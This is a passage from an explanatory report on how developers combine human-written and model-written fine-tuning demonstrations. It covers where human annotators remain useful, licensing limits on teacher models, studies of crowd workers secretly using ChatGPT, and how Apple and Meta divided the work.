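Changing who wrote the prompts mattered, but much less than replacing weak replies with strong ones. The strong replies came from 2024 models, and today's models are considerably better.

### Where people still have the advantage

A model can't reliably demonstrate a task that no model yet does well. Apple used synthetic data to teach its models to call a single software tool, then turned to human annotators for requests that needed several tools and steps. Experts are also needed where an answer's quality depends on judgement, because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether a letter to a grieving client has the right tone.

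Languages and cultures that models know poorly are another case. Ma and colleagues machine-translated their English prompts into Japanese and had two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 405B, answer them. Four of the five base models they trained this way outscored their developers' chat versions on a Japanese edition of MT-Bench. Gemma scored only about 0.3 points higher than Llama, but the models trained on Gemma's answers scored 0.6 to 1.35 points higher than those trained on Llama's.

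Fine-tuning on Japanese demonstrations was enough to improve role play, writing and science, but answers about Japanese history, finance and manners improved clearly only when the base model had first had further pretraining on Japanese text. If a native speaker wrote the demonstrations instead of the teacher model, they would be more accurate, but that would not by itself supply the missing knowledge. Training a base model on many facts it lacks can also increase the chance that it makes things up.

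Translated prompts also leave out questions that Japanese users would have asked. Meta tried not to use machine-translated data for Llama 3, both for this reason and to avoid unnatural phrasing. It made an exception for maths problems, whose simple wording translates well. For open-ended prompts, it hired linguists and native speakers. Translation from English would not produce material like the Telugu poetry that volunteers added to Aya.

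Errors are also more scattered when many annotators write the replies than when one teacher model does, because the model repeats its misconceptions throughout the dataset.

Finally, a developer may not be allowed to use the best teacher model. OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competitors led Databricks to commission Dolly. Ma and colleagues used open models partly because proprietary providers restrict training on their output, and this choice let them release their data under permissive licences. These limits usually come from a provider's terms of use, so a developer has to check the terms for each teacher, including any model that wrote part of a downloaded dataset.

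### Is "human-written" data written by people?

Paying people to write doesn't guarantee that they write the text themselves. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar per summary to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, then ran it on the 46 new ones. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of them, though with so few summaries the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that it seldom mislabelled human writing.

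A larger follow-up found a similar rate on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model for the same task. They then split 720 others into nine groups to test ways of preventing it. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" had almost no effect.

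Workers don't reliably admit to using a model when asked afterwards. Thirty-one workers had almost certainly used one, judging by implausibly fast completion times or traces of ChatGPT's web page in the text they pasted, but only 11 admitted it.

The summaries that the classifier attributed to models were better in one way, keeping 40% of the essential keywords compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also much more alike. They might satisfy a developer who wants accurate summaries, but not one who is paying for variety or independence from existing models.

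These figures are more than three years old and come from a task that models did easily, so they can't be used as the rate for today, or for the screened contractors who write demonstrations for large developers. Veselovsky and colleagues expected their estimates to become outdated quickly as models became more capable and were built into everyday writing tools.

Undisclosed use of models by human writers also makes the difference between human and model data look smaller than it is. If a share $m$ of the "human" replies come from a model as good as the one they are compared with, a study will measure only $1-m$ times the true difference. With $m$ at one third, a real gap of 6 points would look like 4. Using these replies may also break the terms of the service that generated them, without the developer knowing.

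The label "human-written" has never been precise. Aya applies it to machine translations that volunteers have edited, and a spelling checker also changes what a person writes. A buyer learns more from a record of how each example was made, including who wrote the prompt, whether a model drafted the reply and how much of the draft a person changed.

### How developers divide the work

Developers now mix human-written and model-written demonstrations, and give people the parts that models do badly. For its 2025 models, Apple combined human-written demonstrations with a larger range of synthetic data. In maths and coding, models wrote the replies, and Apple filtered them by running code, comparing answers with known ones, or keeping the answer that most attempts agreed on. For tool use, annotators corrected a model's steps as it worked. Apple used both human and synthetic data for its other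 languages, and people still compared replies for the reward model.

Meta had divided the work for Llama 3 in much the same way. Annotators wrote prompts, chose between replies, and could edit the reply they preferred or tell the model how to improve it. Models wrote nearly all the examples that involved very long documents, because people find reading them tedious. Even for languages other than English, where Meta hired native speakers, human annotations made up only 2.4% of the fine-tuning data in those languages. Model-written replies to human prompts made up another 18.8%, and the rest came from existing language-processing datasets and translated reasoning problems.
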